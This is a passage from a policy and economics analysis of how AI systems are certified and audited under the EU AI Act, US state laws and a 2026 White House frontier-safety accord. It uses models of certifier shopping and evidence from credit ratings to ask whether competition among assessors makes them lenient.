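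A company that assesses itself has no need to shop for a lenient assessor, because it is likely to be lenient with itself. Larkfield can also choose its standard, since harmonised standards are voluntary and it may justify another method. But unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the Act does not let Larkfield choose the scope of the assessment. Larkfield cannot assess only the CV ranker and sell both the ranker and the interview scorer as compliant.

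A provider could try to argue that one of its tools isn't high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow procedural task, and the provider decides for itself whether a system qualifies. It must record its reasons, show them to an authority on request and register the system, using a form that the 2026 amendments shortened. A tool that ranks applicants would have trouble qualifying, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

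For biometric systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity and also affects who can do the assessment. The provider has to use a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can adopt) cover the requirements. After that, a provider that applies the standards or specifications in full can assess itself. If neither is ready when the high-risk rules start to apply, all providers of these systems will have to use a notified body.

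Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI follow the assessment procedure in the product law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The European Union clarified in 2026 that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

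The same amendments moved machinery out of this group. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, following the AI Act standards cited in the *Official Journal* will also give a presumption of conformity under the machinery rules.

### Choosing a notified body in any member state

A provider that needs a notified body may generally choose one in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. A Spanish maker of face-recognition software could hire a body in Germany or Malta. National authorities designate and monitor the bodies in their own countries, so the provider also chooses which authority supervises its assessor. The Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts, which gives some protection if a national authority is lax.

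The choice of assessor is limited because a body may assess only the types of system that its designation covers. The 2026 amendments added a list of codes to define that coverage. Three cover biometric systems, eleven refer to product laws, and eight describe the technology, with separate codes for text, for images and video, and for generative AI. A body designated only for text systems could not assess the Spanish company's software. Agents come under a code for "other emerging AI technologies". There may also be few bodies to choose from for now because, according to the amendments, there have been delays in setting up the national arrangements for conformity assessment.

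Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, except that they may use systems they need for their own work. They also may not do anything that could conflict with their independent judgement, and the Act mentions consultancy in particular. The body must document how it protects its impartiality, keep enough qualified staff and carry liability insurance.

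Those rules would stop a notified body from designing a fix for the interview scorer and then certifying it, but the body could still depend on Larkfield's fees. Under this client-pays model, the organisation being assessed selects and pays its assessor. Makers of medical devices have long used notified bodies on the same terms.

The Act makes some forms of shopping harder. Under Annex VII, which sets out the procedure, a provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own where appropriate. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Notified bodies must also tell one another about approvals they refuse, suspend or withdraw. The 2026 amendments extend the part of Annex VII that contains the declaration to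 AI in products.

A provider therefore can't apply to several bodies at once and keep the most favourable result. It can still make informal enquiries before it applies, and it may be able to withdraw when an assessment is going badly. The duty to share information about refusals is much less useful if the body never issues one.

The Commission chooses the notified body for only a small group of providers. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. When one of these systems needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but it cannot promise the body another contract. Promising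 future work is probably the main way clients put pressure on assessors they choose themselves.

The group is small because most high-risk systems need no outside assessment. The European Union notes that biometrics is the only use listed in the Act that currently needs assessment bodies. Product supervisors still oversee most AI in products.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no provider yet has to put a high-risk system through assessment under the Act, so a vendor that already advertises "AI Act certification" is selling preparation for that assessment.

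Notified bodies already authorised under a product law may temporarily assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law if an authority has checked their independence and competence against parts of Article 31. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply. This should prevent a shortage of notified bodies, but some early certificates will come from bodies that have not gone through the full AI Act designation.

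The delay also gives developers a choice about timing. If Larkfield sells its first copy of the interview scorer in the EU in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without an assessment. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so Larkfield would have a reason to describe its changes as small, or to put off fixing the accent problem because the fix might count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

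### American state laws

Texas law gives companies a small reward for following a framework. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, bans several intentional uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk-management framework. It can also avoid liability without following a framework if it discovers the violation through adversarial testing or feedback.

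The Texas law doesn't require a certificate or an outside assessor. Larkfield could choose the framework, decide how to apply it and do the review itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help persuade a court that it had followed a recognised framework, but the state's attorney general could question how good the audit was. An easily obtained certificate is therefore less useful than it would be if certificates were accepted automatically. Larkfield might not need the defence, because under the Texas law unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate.

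Colorado's legislature designed a larger reward in its 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205. The Act required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, whether or not it was intended. A company had a defence if it found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The Act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for managing risk. Here too, the company chose the framework and needed no outside assessor, but it had to prove its defence to the attorney general. Legislators have since reopened the law, first moving its start from February to June 2026, so the 2024 wording shows the original design rather than what a company must do today.

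Both states' laws also leave open what a private certificate covers, although one covering only the CV ranker would be poor evidence about the interview scorer. Neither law requires a certifier, so neither restricts which country's accreditation body oversees one.

Illinois requires audits instead of offering a defence. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Senate Bill 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits start in 2028, and Larkfield would be far too small to need one.

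The Illinois law requires the developers it covers to have an audit every year, so they can't skip one or wait for a favourable year, and the main remaining concern is their choice of auditor. How freely they can choose depends on how strictly the statute's definition of an independent auditor treats a firm that advised on the safeguards it is auditing, or that earns much of its income from the same developer. Because a yearly audit brings a yearly fee, an auditor that hopes to keep the client has more to lose by displeasing it than one hired for a single job.

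### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary agreement on the safety of frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. Signing gives a company no presumption of conformity and no defence in court. Any reward would be goodwill from the government and perhaps a later start for binding rules.

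The accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work. An outside assessor then checks them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

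The third layer requires companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The four layers don't set qualifications for this assessor or include a test of independence. An accounting firm, a testing laboratory or a two-person consultancy could fit the description, as could a firm that had advised the developer on the same controls a month earlier.

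The assessor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer sets its monitoring system to flag one dangerous request in ten, and it does, the assessor could truthfully report that the control works. In terms of the earlier model, the developer sets *r*, the share of defective systems that the written rules would catch, and hires the firm that determines *a*, the share of those that the assessor does catch.

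The companies agreed on dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

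Oddly, each company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. A cautious auditor could use that month to press for better standards, but a developer could also use it to find out what a prospective auditor would accept. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

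Of the regimes here that call for an outside assessor, the accord leaves the most to the developer. The developer largely writes the criteria and picks the assessor, who can be accredited in any country or not at all. It also has some freedom over scope, although the controls must cover a few risks that the accord names. The audit findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers don't require the company to publish them.

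Avani Desai, whose company sells audits, objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, issues a favourable report and turns out to have helped design the controls. Readers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

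Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of assessors' work. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance and audits against AIUC-1, and the article praises the new certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. If the signatories adopted these proposals, firms like Schellman would qualify sooner than most rivals. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the proposals, but the complaint about the accord's wording is correct and easy to check.

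The hard part is deciding which qualifications to require. Desai accepts that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, that auditors know more about controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A rule that admitted only accredited audit firms could shut out researchers who are better at finding dangerous behaviour in a new model. The accord's loose wording lets a developer hire those researchers, but it also allows the developer to hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

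## When does competition between certifiers make them lenient?

In most markets, competition helps the people who use a product because they also choose it. But when a developer picks and pays the assessor while an employer or a regulator relies on the result, assessors compete to please the developer, who may want a certificate that others trust or may just want an easy pass. Economists have built many models of such markets, often with credit rating agencies in mind. The models reach different conclusions about the effect of competition, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what buyers know and what sellers can hide.

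Developers can make certificates less reliable by choosing which results to show, even if every assessor is honest. Competition may also tempt assessors to lower their standards. Because these problems have different causes, fixing one can leave the other unsolved.

### How honest assessors can produce misleading certificates

Suppose half of all interview scorers deserve to pass a fairness assessment, and every assessor passes a good scorer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If 1,000 scorers are each assessed once, 450 good ones and 100 bad ones pass. A certified scorer therefore has an 82 per cent chance (450/550) of being good.

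Now suppose a developer that fails can go to another assessor, up to three in all, and keep the failures private. A good scorer fails all three times with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, and a bad one with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. About 500 good scorers and 244 bad ones end up with certificates, and the chance that a certified scorer is good falls to 67 per cent. For *n* independent attempts, the chance is

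(1 − 0.1ⁿ) / [(1 − 0.1ⁿ) + (1 − 0.8ⁿ)].

| Attempts allowed | Good scorers that get a certificate | Bad scorers that get a certificate | Chance that a certified scorer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 67% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 53% |

After ten attempts, the certificate is barely more informative than a coin toss, even though no assessor has become more lenient. Each one still rejects 80 per cent of the bad scorers it sees, so a regulator who inspected the assessors one by one would find nothing wrong.

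Repeated testing would help buyers if they saw every result, so the harm comes from hiding the failures. An employer who knew that a scorer had failed twice before passing would estimate the chance that it was good at about 7 per cent. If the scorer had passed all three assessments, the chance would be 99 per cent.

These figures assume that the assessors make independent mistakes. If all three played the same recordings to the scorer and applied the same threshold, a scorer that failed once would fail every time. Developers would gain nothing by trying again, and the figure would stay at 82 per cent. Real assessors probably fall in between, because they share standards and training but use different staff and data. If the three assessors reached the same verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the figure would be 73 per cent. However, three published passes from assessors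 with the same blind spot are no stronger evidence than one, which is the "correlated false confidence" that AIUC warned about.

Assessors disagree most about products that are hard to assess. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why inflated credit ratings became a serious problem only shortly before the financial crisis, even though issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast, but the issuer can shop among the agencies. Suppose three agencies score an asset out of 100 and their errors follow a bell curve. The highest of the three scores will be too high by an average of 1.7 points if the standard deviation of the errors is 2 points, and by 17 points if it is 20.

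Fairness in hiring looks more like the second case. Because measures of fairness can conflict, a developer with a bad product has a reasonable chance of finding an assessor that will pass it.

### When a lenient pass pays

An assessor that passes a bad product may collect a fee it would otherwise lose, but it risks its future business if the truth comes out. It stays strict only if

*F* < *q* × *V*,

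where *F* is the fee it gains from the lenient pass, *q* is the probability of exposure and *V* is the future profit that exposure would destroy.

Suppose the fee is £30,000, the probability of exposure is 5 per cent and the future profit is £1,000,000. A lenient pass has an expected cost of £50,000, so the assessor stays strict. Then a rival opens and takes half of its future clients. The expected cost falls to £25,000, which is less than the fee, so the lenient pass becomes worthwhile even though the assessor's staff are as honest as before.

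A rival that competes on price has a less predictable effect. If it forces the assessor to halve its fees, and the assessor has no costs, the fee and the future profit both fall by half. The £15,000 fee is then less than the £25,000 expected cost of exposure, so the assessor stays strict. But real audits cost money. If each one costs £10,000, halving the fee cuts the profit on it from £20,000 to £5,000. Future profit drops to £250,000 and the expected cost of exposure drops to £12,500, which is less than the £15,000 fee, so the assessor becomes lenient.

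The future profit also depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, £100,000 a year for ever has a present value of £1,000,000. A partner who plans to retire in two years has at most £200,000 at stake, and 5 per cent of that is £10,000.

*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) models a certifier that weighs a bribe today against its future profits. An impatient certifier can stay honest only by making its certificates less precise, because a producer will pay less to move up a grade if the grades are closer in value. If a top certificate is worth £100,000 and a lower one nothing, a bad producer would pay a bribe of up to £100,000 for the top one. If the scheme sometimes gives good products the lower certificate too, that certificate might be worth £60,000, and the producer would then pay at most £40,000. The paper also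 describes a 2005 model by Strausz in which an impatient certifier has to charge more than an ordinary monopolist to remain credible. A buyer or regulator who wants honest certificates might therefore worry about a certifier with very low prices.

### Buyers who take ratings at face value

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) derives the same rule for credit rating agencies and then adds a second agency. In its model, an issuer has an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default. An agency posts its fee, examines the investment with imperfect accuracy and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. If a default later reveals that the agency lied, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

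The agency lies whenever its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. That loss depends on the agency's accuracy and on how often bad investments default. Suppose the agency is right 90 per cent of the time and one bad investment in five defaults. If it gives a good rating to an investment that it believes is bad, the probability that it will be exposed is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent.

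The size of the fee depends on the mix of investors. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and discount its ratings accordingly. Trusting investors believe any rating they see, and without one they still assume that the investment has an even chance of being good. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating adds to the issuer's revenue and the more the agency can charge for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect inflated ratings in boom times, when more investors are trusting and there are fewer defaults to expose false ratings.

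Their main result is that two truthful agencies can do more harm than one. If a single truthful agency proposes a bad rating, the issuer turns it down and sells the investment unrated. With two agencies, the issuer may get one good rating and one bad one, and it publishes only the good one. Trusting investors then buy too much, and the issuer sets a price so high that sophisticated investors stay out.

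The result holds only when both markets are equally honest and enough investors are trusting. Two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. Adding a second agency can itself make the agencies truthful, because a second good rating adds less to the issuer's revenue than the first, so neither agency can charge as much and each gains less by lying. This happens only if few investors are trusting and the second rating adds little information.

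Bolton and colleagues then let reputation depend on future fees instead of fixing its value in advance. In this version, a rival reduces today's fee and tomorrow's in the same proportion, as in the price war without costs, so the number of agencies no longer affects whether they lie. One agency always does better than two because the issuer has fewer chances to shop. But this version covers only two periods and leaves out the agencies' operating costs. Bolton and colleagues point to evidence that corporate bond ratings became less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, grew, but it can't show which of the two mechanisms was responsible.

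### Hidden rejections and the lower tier

Secrecy can cause trouble even when buyers aren't trusting. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models a market in which buyers draw the right conclusions from what they see, and certifiers never lie or make mistakes. A product can be of high quality, low quality or so bad that nobody should buy it. A top-tier certifier approves only high-quality products, while a lower-tier certifier also approves low-quality ones. Neither publishes its rejections. The main example is academic journals, where an author rejected by a leading journal can quietly try a lesser one.

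A seller that isn't sure of its product's quality can apply straight to the lower tier or try the top tier first. Trying the top tier takes time, and buyers may hear about a rejection. But the more sellers try it, the worse a lower-tier certificate looks to buyers. Suppose half of the acceptable products are of high quality and buyers never hear about rejections. If every seller goes straight to the lower tier, a product with a lower-tier certificate has a 50 per cent chance of being high quality. If half of the sellers try the top tier first, the chance falls to 33 per cent. If they all do, the chance is zero, because every high-quality product already has a top-tier certificate.

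This stigma gives the remaining sellers a reason to try the top tier too. A lower-tier scheme can therefore lose its reputation without relaxing any of its requirements.

Farhi and colleagues found that no certifier would want to publish its rejections, because each seller prefers a certifier that keeps its failures private. A top-tier monopolist would make the same choice, so removing competition would not change this. A law requiring publication would never harm sellers as a group and would sometimes help them, because fewer would waste time applying to certifiers likely to reject them and the stigma would shrink.

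Publishing rejections has a mixed effect on buyers. When sellers try the top tier first, the two certificates separate high quality from low. If publication leads sellers to go straight to the lower tier, both kinds of product carry the same certificate and buyers learn less. The model probably understates the benefit of publication for AI, because its certifiers always reach the same verdict on the same product. Where assessors make independent mistakes, as in the example of the interview scorers, a record of rejections also shows who kept applying until an assessor passed them by mistake. Farhi and colleagues add that the case for publication would be stronger if buyers were naive.

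### Rival labels and weaker rules

The written rules can weaken too, even when consumers understand them. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) models a market in which consumers will pay more for greener products but can't judge them without a label. Every label is accurate, and consumers know what each one requires. Firms differ in how much it costs them to improve, and each adopts whichever label is most profitable for it, or none. A campaign group sets its standard to maximise total improvement, while an industry association sets its own to maximise the industry's profits.

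In the worked example, firms' costs are spread evenly over a fixed range. The last column shows the sum of the standards, each multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

| Labels on offer | Campaign group's standard and share of firms | Industry's standard and share of firms | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group only | 9.0; 15.6% | None | 1.40 |
| Industry only | None | 2.16; 43.2% | 0.94 |
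| Both | 9.0; 8.4% | 1.53; 42.3% | 1.40 |

When the labels compete, the industry association cuts its standard by more than a quarter. The firms with the lowest costs have gone to the campaign group, so the association designs its label for firms that find improvement more expensive. The campaign group keeps its standard but loses almost half of its firms. Its losses happen to match the gains from previously unlabelled firms, so the total is the same as with the campaign group's label alone.

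That balance depends on costs being evenly spread. Fischer and Lyon found that under other assumptions, two labels can produce less improvement than the campaign group's label alone. In one simulation, small improvements earned most of the extra price. The campaign group relaxed its standard, but its share of firms still fell from 80 to 20 per cent. In another, the group tightened its standard and its share fell from 16 to 5 per cent.

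The industry's standard falls once and then stays put, and the two labels remain different, so this is not a race to the bottom in the sense of a continuing decline. Judging a market by its strictest scheme can also be misleading, because a campaign group could keep a demanding fairness standard for hiring software unchanged while vendors moved to a trade association's easier one. Forest certification is a real example of this kind of competition.

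### When developers look for a strict assessor

Competition can also make certifiers stricter if buyers pay more for a certificate that is hard to get. In the earlier example, Larkfield's faulty scorer had a 0.3 chance of passing with a strict assessor and 0.8 with a lenient one. If fees are the same, Larkfield prefers the strict assessor only if its certificate is worth at least 2.7 times as much (0.8/0.3). If Larkfield repairs the accent problem and the chances rise to 0.9 and 0.95, the strict certificate needs to be worth only 1.06 times as much.

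If employers will pay twice as much for a scorer with the strict certificate, only developers with good scorers will choose that certificate. Employers then learn to treat the lenient certificate as a bad sign, which lowers its value further. The lenient assessor has to become stricter or rely on clients whose customers don't look closely at certificates.

Here Larkfield knows whether its product is good. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies owners who need to persuade users that a product or idea is valuable. Some certifiers care more about the owner's interests and others about the users'. A certifier can approve the product, refuse it or first demand changes, such as a lower price. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt the product or pay more for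 it.

Suppose a good scorer would save an employer £20,000 and a bad one would cost it £80,000. The employer should buy only if the scorer has at least an 80 per cent chance of being good. A pass in one honest assessment puts that chance at 82 per cent, which is enough. But if the employer suspects that developers hide two failures, the chance falls to 67 per cent and it won't buy. A developer would then gladly pay for a way to prove that it applied only once.

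If a good scorer would save £60,000, the employer needs only a 57 per cent chance that the scorer is good. Either certificate is enough, so the developer has no reason to seek a demanding assessor. Lerner and Tirole concluded more generally that an owner whose offering is already more attractive to users chooses a friendlier certifier and makes fewer concessions.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that better standards tended to go to standard-setting bodies that were friendlier to sponsors, and that these bodies required fewer concessions from sponsors. A company that picks an accommodating certifier may therefore have a strong product that hardly needs an endorsement, so its choice alone is poor evidence of certification shopping.

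A certifier can favor sponsors only up to a point. *Certifying New Technologies*, a related paper on standard-setting bodies, finds that in a simple one-off setting, such a body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. If it gives them too little, its endorsement persuades nobody and sponsors have no use for it.

Whether competition makes certifiers lenient also depends on whether developers can collect several certificates. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that takes its fee before the assessment, so it gains nothing directly from passing a bad product. But its reputation affects who applies next time. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, while sellers of bad products want to be mistaken for good ones and stop applying if the certifier is too accurate. Suppose the fee is £10,000 and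 a certificate is worth £40,000. A bad seller with a 0.3 chance of passing gets £12,000 on average before the fee, so it applies. With a 0.2 chance it gets only £8,000, so it stays away. The certifier earns most with a reputation for being fairly accurate, and a very accurate one may lower its accuracy to bring bad sellers back.

If each seller can use only one certifier, competition makes certifiers more accurate. Good sellers go to the more accurate certifier, and bad sellers have to follow them, because a certificate that no good product carries is worthless. If sellers can hold several certificates and each extra one is cheap enough, they apply to both certifiers. Two accurate checks would deter bad sellers, so each certifier has a reason to be less accurate than it would be without a rival.

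Bouvard and Levy's result casts some doubt on vendors' claim that several AI certificates together provide more assurance. The doubt is strongest when two schemes check the same thing and weaker when they cover different subjects, as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 do.

Certifiers may not be strict even when buyers understand the market. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) models two competing audit firms, one more accurate and more expensive than the other. All companies need an audit, and investors know which firm each company used. Competition still puts pressure on the better auditor to behave more like the weaker one, although the market's overall accuracy doesn't change. The paper also lists earlier work in which competition improved information, including a 1999 model by Lizzeri in which a lone certifier reveals very little.

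### Four conditions that separate the outcomes

A strict assessor can charge for its strictness only if buyers can tell its scheme from laxer ones. The supermarket that asked Larkfield for "independent AI certification" is a trusting buyer in Bolton and colleagues' sense, however shrewd its staff, because its purchasing rule treats every certificate alike. Legal rules can have the same effect. Bolton and colleagues note that a fund manager whose regulator permits only highly rated investments has less reason to question the ratings. Better-informed buyers would help against misleading certificates, but in Fischer and Lyon's model an industry may weaken its label's rules even when every buyer has read them.

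**How soon failures show.** A failure costs an assessor less if it comes to light later. In the example with a £30,000 fee, the expected cost of exposure was £50,000. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is worth £31,000 today if the failure comes to light after five years, but £28,000 after six, which is less than the fee and makes the lenient pass worthwhile. Some failures may never come to light. An agent that pays the wrong supplier will probably cause a complaint within days, whereas applicants whom a scorer marks down for their accents see only a rejection letter. Competition should therefore be more dangerous for certificates of fairness than for those covering unauthorised payments.

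Whether competition makes certifiers lenient depends partly on whether rejections are published. Certifiers have little reason to publish them voluntarily, and one that does can come under pressure from a rival that doesn't. The College Board, which owns the SAT, an American university entrance test, used to send colleges all of a student's scores. In 2009 it began letting students choose which ones to send. Farhi and colleagues report that critics suspected a response to the rival ACT test, which had long allowed this. Sellers can also get around a requirement to publish rejections. The law professor John Coffee told the US Senate in 2008 that rating agencies charged one fee to advise a client on its likely rating and a second to issue it. A client that disliked the forecast could decline to buy the rating, leaving no rejection to publish.

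Payment encourages leniency most when it depends on the verdict. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying the agency before it proposes a rating removes its reason to inflate the rating, though the issuer can still hide a bad one. Paying upfront may also weaken the agency's reason to work carefully, since it gets the money either way. Whether rejections stay hidden depends on who chooses the certifier. Farhi and colleagues found the same secrecy when buyers paid the fees, as long as sellers still chose the certifier.

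The history of Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-safety tester, fits this distinction. Insurance companies supported it for its first decades and wanted accurate ratings because they used them to price their policies. In 1935 it broke away from the insurers and began charging manufacturers. Xu and colleagues say that manufacturers still never gained much power over it. They suggest that its near-monopoly may be one reason, along with its corporate culture and enlightened self-interest.

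## Did competition lower the quality of credit ratings and company audits?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for it. Larkfield's assessor would be paid the same way. But ratings are much easier to check afterwards, because researchers can compare them with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Company audits are harder to judge, but researchers have decades of published opinions to work with. Both industries offer evidence on whether competition makes assessors lenient.

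### Fitch's growth in the American bond market

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated American corporate bond ratings. A third agency, Fitch, was founded in 1913 but stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew partly by merging with or buying competitors. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

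*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used the uneven growth of Fitch's market share across industries to study the effect of competition. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in most of the transport industry. If competition affects ratings, Moody's and S&P should have changed their behaviour more in real estate than in transport. The study measured the quality of their ratings in three ways.

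One measure of quality was how high the ratings were. When Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry was 14 percentage points larger, the average company's rating was 0.19 of a notch higher, as if one company in five had moved up a notch, such as from A− to A. The estimate fell to one company in nine, with weaker statistical support, when the analysis followed the same companies over time and allowed for their finances. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

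Becker and Milbourn also compared ratings with bond yields. Investors demand a higher yield on a riskier bond, so an informative rating should be closely related to the yield. The relationship was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was fairly high (the 75th percentile) than in those where it was fairly low (the 25th percentile).

The last measure was how well S&P's ratings predicted defaults. Agencies call safer borrowers "investment grade" and riskier ones "speculative grade". In one specification, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was 13 per cent, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was 31 per cent, so the distinction predicted default less well when Fitch's share was higher.

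That comparison is hard to interpret. The published coefficients imply that the default rate rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent among investment-grade companies but fell from about 2.4 to 1.0 per cent among speculative-grade ones. Much of the change in the ratio therefore came from fewer defaults among companies that already had poor ratings. This specification does not control for the year, and Fitch's share grew throughout the period, so a healthier economy in later years could explain part of the fall in speculative-grade defaults.

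When Becker and Milbourn controlled for the year, the industry and each company's finances, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two-thirds as competition increased. But the sample contained only 186 defaults, 40 of them by investment-grade companies. When they also let the predictive power of ratings differ by year and industry, the effect was in the same direction but only weakly significant.

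### Did Fitch cause the change?

Fitch might have expanded fastest in industries where ratings were already rising for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn therefore used an instrument, a variable that helps predict Fitch's share but should have no other connection with later ratings. They took Fitch's share of each industry in 1995 and assumed that it would move in a straight line to about 35 per cent by 2006. An industry that started at 8 per cent would gain about 2.5 percentage points a year, and one that started at 30 per cent only about 0.5. The predicted shares don't depend on what happened in any individual industry after 1995, so a surprise in 2003, for example, cannot have influenced them.

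With this instrument, the estimated effect on ratings was larger, at about one notch for half of all bonds when Fitch's share rose by 14 points. One of the four versions of the estimate was not statistically significant, and Becker and Milbourn advised against relying on the size of the estimates. The method also assumes that ratings in industries where Fitch started small would otherwise have followed the same trend as ratings in other industries, which nobody can check directly.

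They also tested other explanations. Fitch's share had no clear relationship with an industry's profits or borrowing, so Fitch had not simply expanded in booming industries. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch had a large share, so it had not simply expanded where defaults were hard to predict either.

Selective shopping is a poor explanation for these results, because issuers could not hide a rating from Moody's or S&P. Both agencies had a policy of rating essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. Companies could add a Fitch rating but could not remove the other two, which were the only ratings the study measured. Bonds with a Fitch rating also tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, as one would expect if disappointed issuers sought another opinion from Fitch.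 That pattern would make the measured effect of competition smaller.

Becker and Milbourn prefer an explanation based on reputation. As in the earlier incentive models, a new rival leaves an agency with less future business to protect, so the agency has less reason to guard its reputation. Mistakes in bond ratings also take a long time to appear, since an agency may first rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures.

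### A re-examination that found no effect

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share to measure competition but found no relation between it and ratings. They argued that unobserved features of industries affected both Fitch's market share and ratings. According to Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, the two studies used similar data, and the effect disappeared once Bae and colleagues controlled for these features and left out regulated firms.

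Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for permanent differences between industries, but that control cannot account for a change that affects one industry partway through the period. Suppose that new rules made electricity companies safer from 2001, and that Fitch happened to be winning their business at the time. The companies' ratings would rise along with Fitch's share even if no agency had become more lenient. This problem is especially plausible in regulated industries because Fitch was already strong in finance and utilities in the 1990s. Finance alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Becker and Milbourn's estimate for bond ratings became slightly larger when they left out financial companies.

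The finding that ratings rose with competition is therefore fragile. Bae and colleagues' result does not directly contradict the findings on yields and defaults, because ratings can become less informative without rising on average. But if an unobserved change in an industry distorted the finding on rating levels, it could have distorted those findings too, so evidence from the American corporate market alone doesn't settle whether competition lowered the quality of ratings.

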